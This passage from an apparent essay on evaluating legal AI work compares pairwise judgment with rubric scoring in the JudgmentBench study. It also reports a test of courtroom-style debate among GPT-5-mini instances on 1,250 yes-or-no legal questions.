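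Comparing two answers may work better than scoring each one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then either scored the work with rubrics or chose the better of two pieces. Choosing took less than half the time and reproduced the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for rubric scoring. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, at 66.9% against 54.2%. Yang and colleagues created the quality levels through prompting, which may have produced differences that are easy to sense overall but hard to tie to any one criterion. A comparison also always produces a winner, even when both briefs overstate the precedent.

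In a debate, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's argument. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested a courtroom version modelled on the three-step argument, with one instance of GPT-5-mini as plaintiff, one as defendant and one as judge. It compared this version with a single instance and two other group methods on 1,250 yes-or-no questions. The average scores of the four methods were within 1.5 points of each other. The group methods gave a different answer from the single model on roughly 7.5% to 10% of questions. When the courtroom version disagreed with the single model, it was right 47.0% of the time.

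Disagreement between the two could still help by showing which questions a lawyer should examine more closely. The experiment also left out much of what makes an opponent valuable in court. The debaters had no collection of cases to search, and their questions came from law exams, Japanese civil law, US tax law, privacy policies and a logic test. A real defendant in Case C would look for the decision about reverse engineering that the plaintiff's AI had omitted.
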